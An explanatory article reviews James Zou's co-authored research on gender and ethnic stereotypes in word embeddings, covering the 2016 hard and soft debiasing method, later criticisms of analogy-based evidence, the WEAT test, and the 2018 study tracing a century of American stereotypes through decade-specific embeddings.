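# James Zou's work on gender and ethnic bias in word embeddings

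## Word embeddings and the gender stereotypes found in them in 2016

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary a vector, or list of numbers, so that a computer can compare word meanings by arithmetic. Programs learn the numbers from large collections of text, without a dictionary or human labels, and the vectors reflect patterns in that text, including its stereotypes about women, men and ethnic groups. James Zou co-authored two papers on these stereotypes. The first, from 2016, measured gender bias in a popular embedding and proposed a way to remove it. The second, from 2018, used the same kind of bias to trace a century of American attitudes.

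Zou is an associate professor of biomedical data science at Stanford University, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *James Zou* profile. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reported the first set of results; Zou, then at Microsoft Research, was the third of its five authors. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) reported the second. It credits all four authors with designing the research, and Zou, the last author, with carrying it out and writing it up alongside the lead author, Nikhil Garg.

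### From text to vectors

Embeddings are based on an idea from 1950s linguistics that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain how the software package word2vec turns this idea into numbers. The program starts by giving every word a random vector, then works through the text one word at a time. When it reaches *apricot* in "a tablespoon of apricot jam", it pairs *apricot* with its real neighbours, such as *jam*, and also with a few words drawn at random, such as *aardvark*. For each pair, it estimates the probability that the two words are neighbours. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products to get the inner product, and converts that total to a number between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the vectors slightly so that *apricot* and *jam* have a larger inner product,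 and *apricot* and *aardvark* a smaller one. Once the program has gone through enough text, only the vectors matter. Each word has one fixed vector, even if it has several senses.

Two words can be close together in an embedding without ever appearing side by side, if they occur near the same other words. *Cherry* and *strawberry*, for example, both occur near *pie* and *sugar*. Embeddings can therefore reflect stereotypes that simple counts of phrases would miss. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since writers tend to leave common assumptions unsaid. Counting these phrases would make *nurse* seem a masculine word, but in the embedding it lies closer to *female*.

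The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the inner product and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with three-number vectors, which count how often *pie*, *data* and *computer* occur near a word in Wikipedia. *Information* (5, 3982, 3325) has a cosine of 0.996 with *digital* (5, 1683, 1670) and of 0.018 with *cherry* (442, 8, 2). Dividing by length stops frequent words, which have longer vectors, from looking similar to everything. If every vector already has length one, as in the 2016 paper, the cosine and the inner product are equal.

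Differences between vectors also carry meaning. The step from *man* to *king* is roughly parallel to the step from *woman* to *queen*, so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to x" by computing king − man + woman and finding the word whose vector is nearest the result, which is *queen*. In the same way, Paris − France + Italy lands near *Rome*. However, the nearest word is usually one of the three input words. For "cherry is to red as potato is to x", the arithmetic alone gives *potato* or *potatoes* instead of *brown*. Programmers therefore make the search skip the input words, a practice that later caused considerable trouble.

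### Occupations along the line from she to he

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a public word2vec embedding that represents each of 3 million words and phrases with 300 numbers. Adam Kalai, the paper's last author, wrote in a post for the Social Media Collective that the embedding was trained on 100 billion words of Google News. The team kept only lower-case words and phrases of fewer than 20 characters from the 50,000 most frequent entries, which left 26,377.

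Their simplest test subtracts the vector for *he* from the vector for *she* to get a direction. The cosine between that direction and the vector for an occupation word measures how far the occupation leans towards *she* or *he*. The team preferred these words to *woman* and *man* because *man* has other uses, such as referring to humankind. The occupations nearest to *she* were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite and hairdresser, and those nearest to *he* were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain and architect. The lists leave out words such as *businesswoman*, whose spelling indicates gender.

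To check whether these leanings matched common stereotypes, the team had ten crowd workers in the United States judge each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between their judgements and the occupations' positions in the embedding was 0.51, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation. The team called this a strong correlation, though it leaves much of the order unexplained. The team also repeated the projection in an embedding that a different algorithm, GloVe, had produced from a crawl of the web. The two embeddings' orderings of occupations correlated more closely, at 0.81, so the pattern is not specific to Google News or word2vec.

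The same procedure works with any pair of words, and the paper ends by briefly applying it to race. Along the direction from *minorities* to *whites*, the occupations nearest to *whites* were parliamentarian, advocate, deputy, chancellor, legislator and lawyer. Those nearest to *minorities* were butler, footballer, socialite and crooner. The team called this a strong racial stereotype, but they had no crowd ratings for it, and a single pair of plural nouns is a weak basis for a measurement. They left quantifying racial and ethnic bias to future work.

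### Analogies that nobody picked by hand

An ordinary analogy puzzle begins with three words that somebody has chosen, and the choice may already contain the stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore wrote a generator that takes only *she* and *he* and searches for both remaining words. It gives every pair of words x and y a score:

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

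A pair scores high if the difference between its two word vectors is parallel to the difference between the vectors for *she* and *he*. The threshold δ is the maximum distance allowed between the two words. The team set it at 1, which for vectors of length one means an angle of at most 60 degrees. Two random vectors in 300 dimensions are almost at right angles, about 1.4 apart, so the threshold keeps only pairs of related words. Without it, the best partner on the *she* side for the great majority of words on the *he* side is *her*, because *her* is so much more feminine than a random word. A very small δ yields near-synonyms.

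Ten crowd workers then judged whether each of the 150 pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. The paper's stated threshold was five or more votes, which made 72 pairs appropriate and 29 stereotyped. Queen–king and waitress–waiter were among the appropriate pairs. Among the stereotyped pairs, midwife–doctor received all ten votes, and sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon received nine each. About a third of the pairs, such as kinda–guy, received fewer than five votes on both questions.

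In the paper's appendix, which lists the votes for each pair, 29 pairs have six or more stereotype votes and 38 have five or more. The published count of 29 therefore fits a strict majority of the ten raters. The threshold given in the text, five or more votes, would have raised the count to 38 and made the result look worse for the embedding.

### What the title's analogy is worth

The paper's most famous result, the pairing of *computer programmer* with *homemaker*, is not among the 150 pairs. In *Algorithms can be sexist too*, an article for general readers, Zou (2016) writes that the group first entered "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to X", got *homemaker*, and only afterwards generated pairs in bulk. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, likewise trace the paper's title to the standard three-word arithmetic. Kalai's post lists the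 pair among the generator's finds, but *computer programmer* ranks 57,255th by frequency in the Google News embedding, outside the 50,000 entries used for the published list.

Their main objection concerns the skipping of input words. If the code may not return any word from the question, then "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" is an impossible answer, even for an embedding with no gender bias whatever. Nissim and colleagues changed the code to allow input words and ran the well-known examples again:

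| Question | Answer with input words barred | Answer with input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to x | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to x | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to x | homemaker | computer programmer |

The 2016 team disclosed the rule in an appendix and had a sound reason for it, but few people who repeated the title probably knew about it. The generator has a similar limitation, because a word paired with itself has a difference of zero and the formula gives it a score of zero.

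Still, the right-hand column proves less than it seems to. With input words allowed, the same arithmetic also produces "man is to king as woman is to king", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 0.74 to 0.21. The step from *man* to *woman* is often so short that the nearest word is still the starting word. The answer *computer programmer* is therefore poor evidence that the embedding is neutral. Nor does *homemaker* show that the embedding matches women with homemakers more closely than with programmers, since it is only the nearest word after *computer programmer* is excluded.

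Even that depends on the settings. Nissim and colleagues ran the doctor query through the 2016 formula with δ at 1 and got *nurse* from a vocabulary of 25,000 words, *midwife* from 50,000 and *gynecologist* from 100,000. With δ at 0.8 and the smallest vocabularies, the answer was *doctors*. *Gynecologist* may also reflect who the patients are rather than a stereotype about who practises medicine, since "man is to doctor as dog is to x" gives *veterinarian*. Researchers' expectations can also affect how they read the results. In a 2019 paper on racial bias, Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran a query backwards and still found an answer among the top results that seemed to confirm the bias they were looking for.

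This means the title can't be used as evidence, and neither can its companion in the same paper, "a father is to a doctor as a mother is to a nurse". It also weakens the evidence from the 29 stereotyped pairs, though less. No one chose those questions, and Nissim and colleagues grant that the generator leaves much less room for subjective choice, but a different δ or vocabulary could have produced different pairs and a different count. The occupation results are unaffected, because they come from a cosine between each occupation and one fixed direction, with no search for a nearest word and no words excluded from the answer. Nissim and colleagues maintain that embeddings encode human biases, but they object to using analogies to show it.

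### A test without analogies

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) had found much the same thing with a different method in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a draft of the paper that *Science* published in 2017. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People are quicker when *flower* shares a button with *pleasant* than when *insect* does. The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, uses cosines between word vectors in place of reaction times.

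WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y, say male names and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, say career words and family words. For one name w, the association is its average similarity to the career words minus its average similarity to the family words:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The effect size then compares the two sets of names:

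d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all the names

A positive d means the male names lean further towards career than the female names, and the largest possible value is 2. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the test divides the names into two equal halves in every possible way and calculates the share of divisions that give a larger gap than the real one.

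Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran WEAT on a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text. They found effect sizes of 1.50 for associating flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, 1.81 for male names with career and female names with family, and 1.24 for male terms with science and female terms with the arts. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41. The group took its word lists from earlier psychological studies, removing a few rare names, so it had little freedom to choose words that would produce striking results. The tests also gave significant effects on the Google News embedding. The effect sizes are not directly comparable with those from human studies, because the "subjects" here are words, and later researchers found flaws in WEAT.

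The gender association of an occupation word largely reflects who does the job, which complicates calling it a stereotype. For 50 occupations, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared the gender association of each word with the percentage of women in that job in American labour statistics for 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. This is much higher than the 0.51 correlation with crowd opinion, although the embeddings, occupations and measures all differed. Zou accepted in 2016 that the embedding might be right about programmers, but argued that it could still do harm. If a search engine used it to rank two web pages that were identical except for the names John and Mary, John's page would come first, and the few women in the field would become harder to find. The joint paper presents the same thought experiment with a directory of 127 computer science students at Carnegie Mellon University,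 but the team did not build the search engine.

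## The 2016 method for removing gender bias from word vectors

Removing all gender from an embedding would remove its gender stereotypes, but it would also make the embedding less useful, since a program could no longer tell *sister* from *brother*. In 2015, Ben Schmidt had proposed removing gender entirely by deleting a separate dimension for each of several gendered pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove gender from words such as *nurse* but keep it in words such as *queen*, so they had to establish where gender lies in the embedding and which words to leave unchanged.

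### The gender direction

The occupation rankings relied on one pair, *she* and *he*, but any single pair measures gender imprecisely. *Man* can be an exclamation or a verb, and *grandfather*, unlike *grandmother*, can be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". Each pair also has its own stereotypes, and word counts in any finite sample of text vary partly by chance. As a result, the vector from *grandfather* to *grandmother* is not parallel to the vector from *guy* to *gal*.

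The team therefore combined ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as *sewing*. From each list they kept the 50 most frequent female suggestions and the 50 most frequent male ones, then predicted each word's gender by which word in a pair was closer to it. Predictions using *she* and *he* were correct for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The lowest accuracy for any pair on either list was 75%.

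These results show that the pairs capture gender, but they classify words linked to women by stereotype, such as *sewing*, about as reliably as words that are female by definition, such as *waitress*. Closeness to *she* can't be used to tell the two kinds apart, so the team had to make that distinction separately.

To turn ten pairs into one direction, Zou and his coauthors subtracted each pair's midpoint from its two word vectors, then used principal component analysis to find the line along which the resulting offsets vary most. A vector of length one along that line is the gender direction, g. This line, the first principal component, accounted for most of the variation among the ten pairs, far more than any other component. Among ten random vectors, the variation falls off gradually from one component to the next. One line therefore seems a reasonable summary of what the ten pairs have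 in common, though the method also allows for several dimensions.

### Direct and indirect bias

With g in hand, the team could measure how far the supposedly neutral words lean towards either gender. For a set N of neutral words, direct bias is

DirectBias = mean of |cos(w, g)|^c over all w in N

The vertical bars remove the sign, so female-leaning and male-leaning words don't cancel out. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 1, each word counts in proportion to its lean, while at c = 0, even the slightest lean counts in full. The stricter setting might suit uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable.

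Direct bias was 0.08 for 327 occupation words with c = 1. The team took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. However, random unit vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.046, so the occupations' average is less than twice what chance would produce. It could also reflect a few strongly gendered words among many that are nearly neutral.

Direct bias doesn't cover associations between two neutral words. In the Social Media Collective's *Amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016), Kalai pointed out that deleting names from an embedding wouldn't solve the problem, because *computer programmer* is also closer to *baseball* than to *gymnastics*. The team called this indirect bias. To measure it, they split each word vector w into a gender part, w_g = (w · g)g, and a remainder, w⊥ = w − w_g. They then calculated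 the share of two words' similarity that disappears along with the gender part:

β(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)] / (w · v)

The fraction inside the square brackets is the similarity of the two remainders after rescaling them to length one. β is 0 if neither word has a gender part, because the similarity does not change, and 1 if the words have nothing in common except gender.

The team's example was the line from *softball* to *football*. *Receptionist* was among the five occupations furthest towards *softball*, and gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to that word, as measured by β. The figure was 35% for *waitress* but −1% for *pitcher*, whose link with softball comes from the game itself. At the *football* end, gender accounted for 31% of the similarity to *football* for *businessman* and 2% for *footballer*. Since β is a share of the original similarity, a high value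 may reflect a small change in a weak association.

### Choosing the words to exempt

Far fewer words are gender-specific than neutral, so the team listed the gender-specific ones and treated the rest as neutral. They searched the dictionary database WordNet for definitions containing words such as *female*, *man* or *daughter*, which gave several hundred candidates from the 26,377 words in their filtered vocabulary. They reviewed these by hand and kept 218. They removed *mating*, for example, because its definition mentions a male and a female but the word applies to both.

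The team acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective. When in doubt, they classed a word as neutral, including clothing words such as *vest*, since people of any gender may wear the items. They put *ballerina*, *diva* and *handyman* on the gender-specific list. They also put *beard* and *estrogen* on that list, although some women have beards and men produce small amounts of estrogen. *Nursing* is also difficult to class because the embedding has only one vector for both the profession, which is open to anyone, and breastfeeding, which is gender-specific.

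The team trained a linear support vector machine, a program that looks for a flat boundary between two groups of vectors, to cover the full vocabulary of 3 million entries. The 218 words were one group, and the rest of the filtered vocabulary was the other. Applying the classifier to the remaining entries brought the gender-specific list to 6,449. In Boston University's *Is Your Computer Sexist?* (2016), Venkatesh Saligrama, the paper's fourth author, presented this kind of extension as the way to avoid going through the whole dictionary word by word.

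A good number of the words the classifier added to the gender-specific list are probably neutral, and those words keep their bias. In repeated tests on words held back from training, the classifier was right well over 99% of the time, but labelling every word neutral would also score 99% because so few words are gender-specific. When the team gave the two groups equal weight, accuracy was 95%. The F-score, which falls both when the classifier misses gender-specific words and when it wrongly adds neutral ones, was only 0.63 out of 1.

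The code that Bolukbasi and colleagues released includes an extended list of 1,441 words rather than the paper's 6,449. Running the code with the shorter list on the full vocabulary neutralises at least 5,000 words that the paper's list would have exempted.

### Hard and soft debiasing

Hard debiasing has two steps. The first, neutralising, removes the gender part of every neutral word and rescales what is left to length one:

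new w = (w − w_g) / ‖w − w_g‖

Direct bias for these words is then zero by construction. However, a neutralised word may still lie closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*, because those two words also differ in ways that have nothing to do with g. The second step, equalising, deals with this by making chosen pairs symmetrical. For a pair with average μ, let μ_g be the gender part of the average and ν = μ − μ_g the rest. Each word e in the pair becomes

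new e = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × (e_g − μ_g) / ‖e_g − μ_g‖

Both words now have the same non-gender part, ν, and equal and opposite gender parts. The square root keeps their length at one. Without subtracting μ_g, a pair whose words both lie on the same gender side of the embedding would end up with identical vectors. This would happen to *male* and *female*, which both lie on the female side, perhaps because of phrases such as "male nurse".

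After both steps, every neutral word is exactly as close to one member of a pair as to the other. For example, *babysit* becomes equally close to *grandmother* and *grandfather*, and equally close to *gal* and *guy*, but it can still be closer to the first pair than to the second.

This example of the arithmetic uses an invented three-dimensional embedding. The first axis is g, with positive numbers on the female side, and *she* and *he* are a pair to equalise.

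| Word | Before | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | (0, 0.73, 0.68) |
| receptionist | (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) | (0, 0.68, 0.73) |
| she | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.71, 0.70, 0) |
| he | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | (−0.71, 0.70, 0) |

At the start, *nurse* has a similarity of 0.80 with *she* and 0 with *he*. Neutralising sets the first number of *nurse* to zero and scales up the other two, which changes the similarities to 0.58 and 0.44. A gap remains because *she* has a larger second number than *he*. Equalising gives both pronouns a second number of 0.70, which makes the similarity of *nurse* to each about 0.51. The similarity between *nurse* and *receptionist* stays at about 0.998. Their β is only about 0.0005 because the two words are also nearly alike in the other two dimensions.

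Equalising has a cost. Once *grandfather* and *grandmother* are symmetrical, a language program can no longer tell that "to grandfather a regulation" is a likelier phrase than "to grandmother a regulation". The team therefore offered a softer method, which applies one linear transformation T to the whole embedding and chooses it to minimise

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

Here W contains all the word vectors as columns, N contains only those of the neutral words, and B is the gender direction. The double bars mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. The first term grows as the similarities between words move away from their original values, and the second grows with the neutral words' remaining gender component. A very large λ removes that component completely, as neutralising does, while a small λ keeps the embedding closer to the original. The team used λ = 0.2.

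### How the debiased embedding performed

The team ran their analogy generator again on the debiased embedding and had crowd workers rate the new pairs. The share of the top 150 pairs that a majority judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6% after hard debiasing, while the number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes. The published percentages again match a threshold of six votes out of ten for counting a pair as stereotyped. With a threshold of five, the share still falls from 25% to 9%, according to the appendix.

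Much of this fall follows from the design. If *she* and *he* are among the equalised pairs, the difference between them lies exactly along g, while the difference between two neutralised words has no component along g. The generator then gives a pair such as nurse–surgeon a score of zero, so it can't appear on the new list. All nine pairs that a majority still found stereotyped, including hostess–bartender, diva–superstar and maid–housekeeper, contain at least one of the 218 words that the team had exempted. The test shows that the procedure worked as designed, and how much depends on the list of exemptions.

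To check whether debiasing had damaged the embedding, they then scored it on three benchmarks, where higher scores are better. Two standard ones, RG and WS, test whether related words have similar vectors, and the third tests analogies.

| Benchmark | Original embedding | After hard debiasing | After soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| WS | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

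In the full embedding of 3 million entries, no score fell by more than 0.3. This is good evidence that debiasing did not make the embedding less useful in general, at least for tasks like these. The team did not test the debiased embedding in a working application such as a search engine or a program that screens résumés.

The team's only evidence on indirect bias was the softball–football example. After hard debiasing, *infielder* and *major leaguer* joined *pitcher* at the softball end, and *receptionist* and *waitress* dropped out of the top five. *Bookkeeper* fell only from second place to fourth. The team called the changes promising but said they could not quantify the method's success because they had no ground truth for the indirect effects of gender. Gonen and Goldberg's 2019 criticism focused on indirect bias.

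### The argument over whether to debias

The team wanted to debias embeddings mainly because software that learns from an unequal world can amplify its inequality. They anticipated the objection that embeddings only reflect society, so people should debias society instead. They replied that, since computer systems increasingly relied on embeddings, less biased ones could help reduce bias in society "in a small way", and that machine learning should at least not make it worse. Kalai added in his post that people who try to ignore their own gender associations when hiring face a constant struggle, whereas a programmer has to remove an association from a computer only once.

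Zou (2016) made this case to general readers in *Removing gender bias from algorithms*, an essay that first appeared in The Conversation and that the World Economic Forum republished as *Algorithms can be sexist too*. Zou called an unbiased alternative important because even an accurate embedding could do harm. Zou also wrote that the method "removes the biased stereotypes" without making the embedding less useful overall. The claim about stereotypes is stronger than the paper's results, in which some stereotyped analogies remained. Zou also overstated the role of ordinary people, describing them as identifying which connections to keep and which to remove. In the paper, the team picked the 218 exempt words, and crowd workers supplied some of the pairs to equalise and rated the results.

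In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Silicon Valley's Sexist Algorithms* (2016), Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the WEAT study, objected that removing bias automatically could distort a computer's model of the world and make its predictions worse. An association that is a terrible prejudice in one application might be exactly the information that another needs. Bolukbasi and colleagues had partly conceded this, accepting that gender associations could be useful statistics in special cases. In KPBS's *He's Brilliant, She's Lovely* (2016), Kalai gave the example of targeting health advertisements. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether to remove bias by default. Given the risk of amplifying discrimination, the team advised developers to "err on the side of neutrality" and use the debiased embeddings wherever possible.

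Joanna Bryson, another co-author of the WEAT study, was more concerned about who would decide what to change. Bryson (2016) wrote that computers that generate language from altered meanings might gradually change how people talk and think, and that technology companies would then be setting the new norms. Bryson called this "injected subliminal cultural change" and preferred to use AI to measure bias, so that people could change their culture deliberately. According to KPBS, Kalai's response was that the team offered a technique and not a debiased embedding, because computer scientists should not be the ones to choose between good and bad biases. But the team's code page offers a hard-debiased Google News embedding for download. Anyone who uses it accepts the team's judgements about *vest* and *diva*, probably without knowing about them. Bryson's concern therefore applies to this method,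 even though its aims are much narrower than cultural change.

Bryson and Narayanan proposed intervening at a later stage. In their 2016 draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argued that only harmful consequences distinguish prejudice from other learned associations, so no purely mathematical procedure can pick it out. The version published in *Science*, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, instead recommends explicit rules for acceptable behaviour, such as mathematical standards of non-discrimination for a program that screens résumés. This approach leaves the information in the embedding and restricts what a program may do with it. It works best when developers know which decision they need to make fair. Bolukbasi and colleagues pointed out that an embedding is not tied to a particular decision. Developers may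 also build it into programs that nobody checks for bias.

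## Measuring a century of gender and ethnic stereotypes, 2017 to 2018

Embeddings trained on the books of the 1910s reflect how writers of that decade described people, so a historian may want to keep the stereotypes that debiasing tries to remove. According to Stanford News, Londa Schiebinger, a history professor at Stanford, contacted Zou after reading the earlier work on debiasing. The linguist Dan Jurafsky and Nikhil Garg, then a graduate student in electrical engineering, joined them. Zou described embeddings as "a microscope to study historical changes in stereotypes" and proposed using the stereotypes instead of removing them. The group posted a preprint in November 2017 and published the final paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2018.

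### One embedding for each decade

Garg and colleagues used nine existing word2vec embeddings, one for each decade from 1910 to 1990. Jurafsky and two other researchers had trained them on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English, which balances fiction and non-fiction. Garg's team also trained embeddings on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005, in overlapping three-year windows. For the present day, they used the Google News embedding that the 2016 paper had tried to debias.

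The team took the share of women and of each ethnic group in each occupation from census records. These records classify jobs from every decade by the 1950 categories, which makes the decades comparable. The team then matched the categories to single words by hand, so chemical engineers and electrical engineers both count as *engineer*.

The team represented men with 20 words such as *he*, *uncle* and *sons*, and women with 20 such as *she*, *aunt* and *daughters*. Ethnic groups have no pronouns, so the team used surnames. For each group, they took the most distinctive surnames and the most common ones, then kept the 20 that appeared most often in the historical embeddings. The Asian list is mostly Chinese (Wong, Huang, Chen), with a few names such as Kim, Khan and Singh, so it reveals little about attitudes to groups such as Japanese or Filipino Americans. Surnames also don't distinguish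 Asian Americans from people living in Asia.

The same procedure gave almost identical surname lists for Black and White Americans, so the team left Black Americans out. This is a large gap in a history of American stereotypes. The overlap also affects the comparison group, because the "White" list includes Jackson, Williams and Robinson, surnames that many Black Americans share.

### The relative norm difference

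The bias score compares distances. The team averaged the vectors for each group's words to get two group vectors, v₁ and v₂, then measured how far each neutral word v lies from both:

relative norm difference = sum of (‖v − v₁‖ − ‖v − v₂‖) over all neutral words v

Dividing by the number of neutral words gives an average score. If group 1 is men and group 2 is women, a positive score means that the words lie closer to women. (The paper's overview describes the subtraction the other way round, but its formula and graphs follow this order.) In an invented two-dimensional example, the average vector is (0.9, 0.3) for men and (0.3, 0.9) for women:

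| Word | Vector | Distance from men | Distance from women | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0, 1) | 1.140 | 0.316 | +0.824 |
| engineer | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.316 | 0.583 | −0.267 |

The two words average about +0.28, so as a set they lean towards women even though *engineer* leans towards men. Scores in real embeddings are much smaller, mostly between −0.15 and 0.15.

Distances have a drawback here that inner products do not. Every neutral vector has length one, but a group average is shorter, especially when the group's words differ widely from one another. Since ‖v − v₁‖² = 1 + ‖v₁‖² − 2(v · v₁), the score depends partly on the lengths of the two averages, which have nothing to do with v. A difference in length shifts the scores of all neutral words by roughly the same amount, so their ranking hardly changes, but the score for a word set could have the wrong sign. The team reported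 that scores from inner products correlate with theirs at more than 0.95 in most cases, but a correlation can't detect a constant shift. They also found that the scatter within most groups stayed fairly steady over the century, so this effect probably doesn't explain the trends.

### Checks against the census and old surveys

Before interpreting the history, the team compared their scores with outside data. The results below use r², the share of the variation in one quantity explained by its straight-line relationship with the other.

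| Comparison | Data points | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Google News scores and women's share of occupations | 66 | 0.499 |
| The same, with an embedding of web text | 66 | 0.149 |
| The same, with an embedding of Wikipedia and newswire text | 66 | 0.105 |
| Google News scores and Hispanic share of occupations | 64 | 0.279 |
| Google News scores and Asian share of occupations | 64 | 0.065 |
| Scores for 1990 and human ratings of adjectives from 1990 | 230 | 0.095 |
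| Scores for 1970 and human ratings of adjectives from 1977 | 230 | 0.062 |

All of these relationships are statistically significant, but most are weak. The paper's main text emphasises the first, which is by far the strongest. The two rows on adjectives use people's ratings of how strongly words such as *headstrong* and *fickle* suggested a man or a woman. The team said that the embeddings capture these stereotypes "although noisily", which is fair. The main text gives an r² of at least 0.095 for both years; the lower figure for 1970 comes from the regression tables in the supplement.

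In the decade-by-decade embeddings, women's share of an occupation accounts for 12% to 29% of the variation in scores. The average occupation's score also moved towards women from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women's employment in these occupations rose. The team concluded that a given score corresponds to about the same share of women in any decade, because a single line fitted to all 638 data points has an r² of 0.236, and adding a term for each decade raises it only to 0.298.

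The regression tables cast doubt on this. An occupation with equal numbers of men and women would score −0.049 in 1950 and −0.028 in 1990. On the single line, that change would correspond to a rise of about 40 percentage points in women's share. So the same score doesn't indicate the same share of women in both decades, and employment alone can't explain the movement towards women. Garg and colleagues wrote in the preprint that a balanced occupation scored about zero in every decade, but the published version reports a consistent additional bias towards men.

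The team also used surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Princeton students chose traits they thought typical of Chinese people. The survey scores account for 15% of the variation in the embedding scores. Changes in the students' views between 1933 and 1969 correlate more strongly with changes in the embeddings (r² = 0.472), but that comparison covers only 12 adjectives.

Another check helps show whether an occupation's gender association is a stereotype or just reflects who does the job. For 44 occupations, the team had both census figures and the crowd ratings from the 2016 study. On their own, the ratings account for 65.5% of the variation in Google News scores, and women's share of the occupation accounts for 45.2%. When the team put both into one regression, the ratings remained a strong predictor (P < 0.00001), but women's share no longer had a significant effect (P = 0.203). P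 is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect.

This is the best evidence in either paper that embeddings contain more than employment statistics. *Nurse* and *housekeeper*, for instance, lie closer to words for women than the share of women in those jobs alone would predict. However, the two predictors overlap heavily, presumably because crowd workers know who does most of these jobs. Forty-four occupations are also a small sample for separating their effects, so the regression can't show that the share of women has no effect of its own.

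### Adjectives about women

To find out when descriptions of women changed, Garg and colleagues scored a long list of adjectives in every decade and calculated the correlation between each pair of decades. Neighbouring decades usually had similar scores, but the scores changed sharply between the 1960s and 1970s, which the team connected with the women's movement. This change differed significantly from those at other points in the century (P < 0.0001).

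The date is less certain than that figure suggests. The test compares seven differences between correlations with 49 others, and these overlap because they all come from the same nine embeddings. When the team repeated the analysis with vectors that another algorithm produced from the same text, the largest break came between the 1970s and 1980s, and several earlier breaks were also significant. There was a real change in the later twentieth century, but the method can't reliably date it to one decade.

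The words themselves changed too. These are the five adjectives that lean most towards women and towards Asian surnames in three of the embeddings:

| Group | 1910 | 1950 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | charming, placid, delicate, passionate, sweet | delicate, sweet, charming, transparent, placid | maternal, morbid, artificial, physical, caring |
| Asian surnames, compared with White surnames | irresponsible, envious, barbaric, aggressive, transparent | disorganized, outrageous, pompous, unstable, effeminate | inhibited, passive, dissolute, haughty, complacent |

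*Hysterical* was among the five words most associated with women in 1920 but had dropped out of the top 100 by 1990, while *emotional* rose. The team warned against drawing strong conclusions from single words, because in the Google News embedding *hysterical* is more closely associated with women than *emotional* is.

They also tested two shorter lists. The 28 words for competence, such as *intelligent* and *logical*, moved towards women by about 0.005 per decade from 1960 to 1990. At that rate they would have become neutral shortly after 2020. The 25 words for appearance, such as *attractive* and *ugly*, showed no significant trend.

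The team did not test whether the trends for competence and appearance words differed, and their regression tables imply a gap of little more than one standard error, well within chance. Words for gender-balanced occupations also moved towards women by about 0.005 per decade over the same period, so the shift in competence words could be part of a general drift unrelated to intelligence. The results therefore don't establish that writers began to credit women with intelligence while judging their looks as before.

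### Asian surnames, and Islam in the *New York Times*

In 1910, the ten adjectives closest to Asian surnames included *barbaric*, *monstrous*, *hateful* and *cruel*. By 1990 the list included *passive*, *sensitive* and *inhibited*, which fit a later stereotype of Asian Americans. Another group of words, for outsiders, moved away from Asian surnames fairly steadily over the century, except around the Second World War.

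The full list of adjectives showed two significant breaks, between the 1950s and 1960s (P = 0.011) and between the 1970s and 1980s (P < 0.001). Garg and colleagues connected the first with the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965, which led to a sharp rise in Asian immigration, and the second with the growth of a second generation of Asian Americans. The 1965 date fits the first break poorly, because much of the law's influence should appear between the 1960s and 1970s, where the test showed no significant break.

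Hispanic surnames served as a kind of control, because no single event dominated Hispanic immigration. The team described the changes for these surnames as steady, but the supplement lists a significant break between the 1920s and 1930s (P = 0.002) that they did not explain. A century contains so many events that almost any break would fall near one. The team called these analyses exploratory and said they were not trying to establish causes.

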